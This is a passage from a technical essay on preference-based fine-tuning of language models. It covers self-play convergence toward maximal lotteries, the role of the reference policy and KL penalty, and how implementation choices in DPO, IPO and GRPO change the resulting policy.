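The policy still cycles among the three answers, but it now spirals toward the maximal lottery, which treats them all alike. Its most common answer changes from X to Z to Y, and the policy from the third round is easier to beat than the one from the second. A developer who stopped after round 5 would get a policy that favors Y, although μ rarely gives Y and the maximal lottery doesn't favor it.

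The rounds converge because, as shown earlier, an anchored equilibrium is closer than its reference to every maximal lottery ν, by at least the distance it has moved. In each round, therefore,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi_{k+1})\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|\pi_k)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k).$$

The total movement over all rounds cannot exceed KL(ν‖μ), so the moves shrink toward zero. If a policy that gives every response some probability stops moving, all responses must have the same win rate against it, and it is an equilibrium. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, the divergence from the nearest unpenalized equilibrium likewise falls in each round until the reference is itself an equilibrium.

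### Do the proofs cover text?

Perolat and colleagues prove convergence only when every equilibrium gives all actions some probability, though they conjecture that it holds more widely. Liu and colleagues assume that at least one equilibrium gives some probability to every response the starting model can produce. A language model gives almost every string some tiny probability, so this assumption would require an equilibrium that sometimes outputs gibberish. The 70–30 example also violates the assumption, because its only equilibrium never gives B, but the rounds still converge.

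A weaker guarantee does not need the condition. Take logarithms in the update for each round and use the fact that a policy ties with itself. This gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y)}{\pi_k(y)}=\frac{P(y\succ\pi_{k+1})-\frac12}{\tau}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k).$$

Now sum both sides over K rounds. The left-hand side adds up to at most log(1/μ(y)) and the divergences are never negative, so y's average win rate against the K policies is at most

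$$\frac12+\frac{\tau}{K}\log\frac{1}{\mu(y)}.$$

This bound still depends on the original reference model, but less so with each round. For the earlier 500-token text, 255 nats from μ, the bound is vacuous until about round 51 at τ = 0.1. The bound also applies to the average of the policies, not to the last policy, which a developer would use.

Wang and colleagues describe their convergence rate as linear, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but they prove this only for the penalized game within each round. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the rate for reaching the original equilibrium as roughly 1/δ² steps for an error of δ, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many steps.

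Chen and colleagues study an alternative with no reference policy in its objective, the optimistic multiplicative weights update from 2018. This is a form of mirror descent that anticipates the opponent's next move, which damps the rotation. It first takes a trial step, then uses win rates against the trial policy to compute the real step. After an initial phase, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step, but the proof again assumes that the equilibrium gives every response positive probability. The bound on the initial phase grows with the inverse sixth power of the smallest equilibrium probability. With a thousand responses, that factor is at least 10¹⁸, so the theorem can't be used to estimate training time on text.

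Evidence from small games is better. On Leduc poker, a simplified form of poker, Perolat and colleagues found that resetting the reference let training converge even with very strong penalties. When they shrank the penalty instead, training could diverge once the penalty became too weak. Sokota and colleagues needed fewer than 1,000 iterations on the same game to match the exploitability that a method from this earlier line of work reached after 200,000. *NashPG* (2025) compares three methods on Leduc and the even smaller Kuhn poker, and all three did worst when the penalty was very weak or very strong. With a fixed reference, a strong penalty moved the solution away from the Nash equilibrium, but with a moving reference it mainly slowed training.

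### Experiments with language models

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on prompts about safety in three rounds, using a preference model fitted to public datasets to judge the responses. They replaced the reference and the opponent with the current policy after a fixed number of steps, because it is hard to tell when a language model has reached an equilibrium. A separate model then scored the harmfulness of responses to two sets of prompts, and GPT-4o compared those responses with the original model's.

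| Policy | Harm score, first set | Harm score, second set | GPT-4o prefers it | GPT-4o prefers the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 6.37 | 11.33 | | |
| round 1 | −3.76 | 4.93 | 51.8% | 21.7% |
| round 2 | −8.96 | −0.87 | 69.9% | 10.8% |
| round 3 | −11.38 | −3.86 | 79.5% | 9.6% |
| without self-play | −4.18 | 6.41 | 30.1% | 15.7% |

Lower scores indicate greater safety. The run in the last row used as many prompts as the three rounds together but no self-play, and GPT-4o judged more than half of those comparisons to be ties. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy overfitted to its opponent. On Llama-3-8B, four rounds raised the average score on six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction following from 33.2 to 34.0. This gain is small, and the benchmarks mostly do not measure preferences.

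In another comparison, resetting the reference worked clearly better than keeping it fixed. Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation of the theory. The result is consistent with the theory, but a moving reference also lets the policy move further from its starting point, and a smaller τ with a fixed reference might have helped for the same reason. The experiment also used three other models, not people, to evaluate the outputs, so it doesn't show that the policy recovered true human preferences.

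Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations and report that their method won more than half of comparisons against DPO and two iterative methods. That is encouraging, but the maximal lottery must win at least half of its comparisons against every rival, and nobody can search all rivals in a space of texts.

Even if training found the exact equilibrium, it would be the equilibrium of the learned preference model, including that model's errors. Wang and colleagues' phrase is also accurate only in some senses of "represent". People on average prefer no other policy to the maximal lottery, but its probabilities need not match their choices.

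In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) use two penalties to do what a single penalty usually does. One keeps the policy close to the original reference. The other keeps it close to a recent version of itself, which stabilizes training without changing where it ends up. They no longer need the first penalty to stop the cycling, but they keep it because they want a policy close to the original model, so the target is still the anchored equilibrium. A developer who keeps the anchor with this method has to defend it as a choice about the model's behavior.

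### What the starting model still decides

Even without a fixed reference, the starting policy π₀ can affect which equilibrium training reaches, because ties can give the preference game many equilibria. Wang and colleagues treat the equilibrium as unique. Chen and colleagues prove that if some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, their method can converge only to the equilibrium ν with the smallest KL(ν‖π₀). When training starts from μ, this is the same equilibrium that the regularized solution approaches as the KL penalty shrinks to zero.

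When some responses drop out of the equilibrium, the final policy also depends on the path training takes. Suppose A₁ and A₂ tie, A₁ beats every other response with 90% of the vote, and A₂ beats them with 60%. The starting model gives A₁ and A₂ 10% each, and its other responses tie with each other. Any mix of A₁ and A₂ is an equilibrium. With a fixed reference μ, shrinking the penalty leads to an even mix. With a moving reference and a large τ, so that each round is a small step, A₁'s log-probability rises four times as fast as A₂'s until the other responses disappear. Training ends with about 83% A₁ and 17% A₂, because the final mix depends on how each did against responses that the policy no longer gives.

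The starting model also limits what training can discover, because a run has to sample a response before anyone can compare it. If μ gives one of two answers once in a million tries, and 70% of people prefer that answer, the exact formula makes it the more common one after seven rounds at τ = 0.1. But in 100,000 samples from μ, there is only about a 10% chance that it appears.

Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* for a game they construct, where a standard iterative method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/τ. At τ = 0.01, their bound implies that with 95% probability the method is still far from equilibrium after about 900 million samples. The game is a worst case, and at τ = 0.1 the bound is too small to matter. Their remedy adds a second policy that searches for opponents the current policy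 has not learned to handle. In experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a practical version beat the other methods they tested.

Finally, training stops after a finite number of steps, and stopping early works like a penalty. If mirror descent starts at μ and maximizes a fixed reward r with no penalty, the policy after t steps is proportional to μ(y)·exp(ηt·r(y)). This is the RLHF policy with τ = 1/(ηt). In the 70–30 example, after four steps with η = 1, the policy chooses A 77% of the time, just as RLHF does at τ = 0.25. Real networks follow this rule only approximately, but training without a KL term can still have an effective τ, set by the learning rate and the length of the run.

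### Staying close without a penalty

"RL's Razor" is Shenfeld and colleagues' name for the tendency, mentioned earlier, of reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs to stay close to the original model. According to Lambert, they looked for the cause by separating the effect of training on the model's own samples from the effect of lowering the probability of bad outputs. Training on the model's own samples accounted for the whole advantage over supervised fine-tuning, and lowering the probability of bad outputs had no visible effect.

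Suppose, for example, that a model solves a problem by one method 9% of the time, by another 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Both methods earn the full reward. Unpenalized mirror descent raises both probabilities in proportion, so it ends with 90% and 10%. That policy is 2.3 nats from the original model, the smallest possible distance for a policy that always succeeds. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of the second method would instead lead to a policy that always uses that method, which earns the same reward but is 4.6 nats from the original.

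This helps explain why developers of reasoning models can do without the penalty. DAPO, a 2025 recipe for such models, left it out, as did the later GLM and Kimi recipes mentioned at the start. But the example also shows that, even without the penalty, the starting model still sets the proportions of two answers when the reward does not distinguish between them. On a contested question where people split evenly, a model trained without the penalty should keep its original leaning, apart from random drift during training.

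### When the penalty does not do what τ suggests

Conversely, a penalty in the objective can have no effect on the policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is a risk for DPO. Unanimous comparisons produce an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy never gives the losing response, however large τ is.

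Annotators can agree unanimously even when the population is divided. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time, and a single annotator always produces a unanimous record. Azar and colleagues tested DPO on such data, using three responses and comparing each pair once. One response won both of its comparisons, and DPO moved toward always giving that response at every τ they tried. They think standard RLHF suffers less because its reward model usually doesn't reach the extreme rewards that would fit the data best, which helps the anchor continue to constrain the policy.

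Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the win rate, which cannot exceed one. If everyone prefers A and μ is uniform over two responses, the IPO policy chooses A 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3% of the time at τ = 0.1. These probabilities are the same as in the anchored equilibrium. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that an online version of IPO that compares fresh samples from the current policy makes the same updates as simple self-play in the penalized game.

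Programming choices can also change the target. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so training estimates the KL divergence from sampled responses. Lambert gives the basic estimate, log π(y) − log μ(y) for a response y drawn from the policy. This estimate is correct on average, but training uses gradients, and the gradient depends on where the estimate enters the calculation.

If a developer subtracts τ times the estimate from the reward, the training target is the usual RLHF policy. If the developer instead adds this term to the loss and differentiates it with the samples held fixed, only log π(y) varies. Its gradient averages zero under the policy because probabilities always sum to one, so the penalty adds noise but does not, on average, move the policy toward μ.

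Another common estimate is μ(y)/π(y) − 1 − log(μ(y)/π(y)). It has the same average wherever π gives every response some probability, and it is never negative. The original version of GRPO puts it in the loss. With samples from the current policy, its average gradient there is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\left(1-\frac{\mu(y)}{\pi(y)}\right)\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]=-\sum_y\mu(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y),$$

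which is the gradient of KL(μ‖π), the forward divergence. The table gives the resulting policies for the 70–30 example, with a fitted reward, μ(A) = 0.1 and τ = 0.1.

| Estimate and its place | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| log-ratio in the reward | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| log-ratio in the loss | 100% | 0% |
| second estimate in the loss | about 90% | about 10% |

All three programs would report a KL penalty with the same coefficient, and their estimates of the penalty would agree on average for any given policy. Yet the response that 30% of people prefer appears once in ten answers with one program, once in five hundred with another and never with the third. Many implementations save computation by reusing samples from an older version of the policy, which changes the gradient again unless the program corrects for it.
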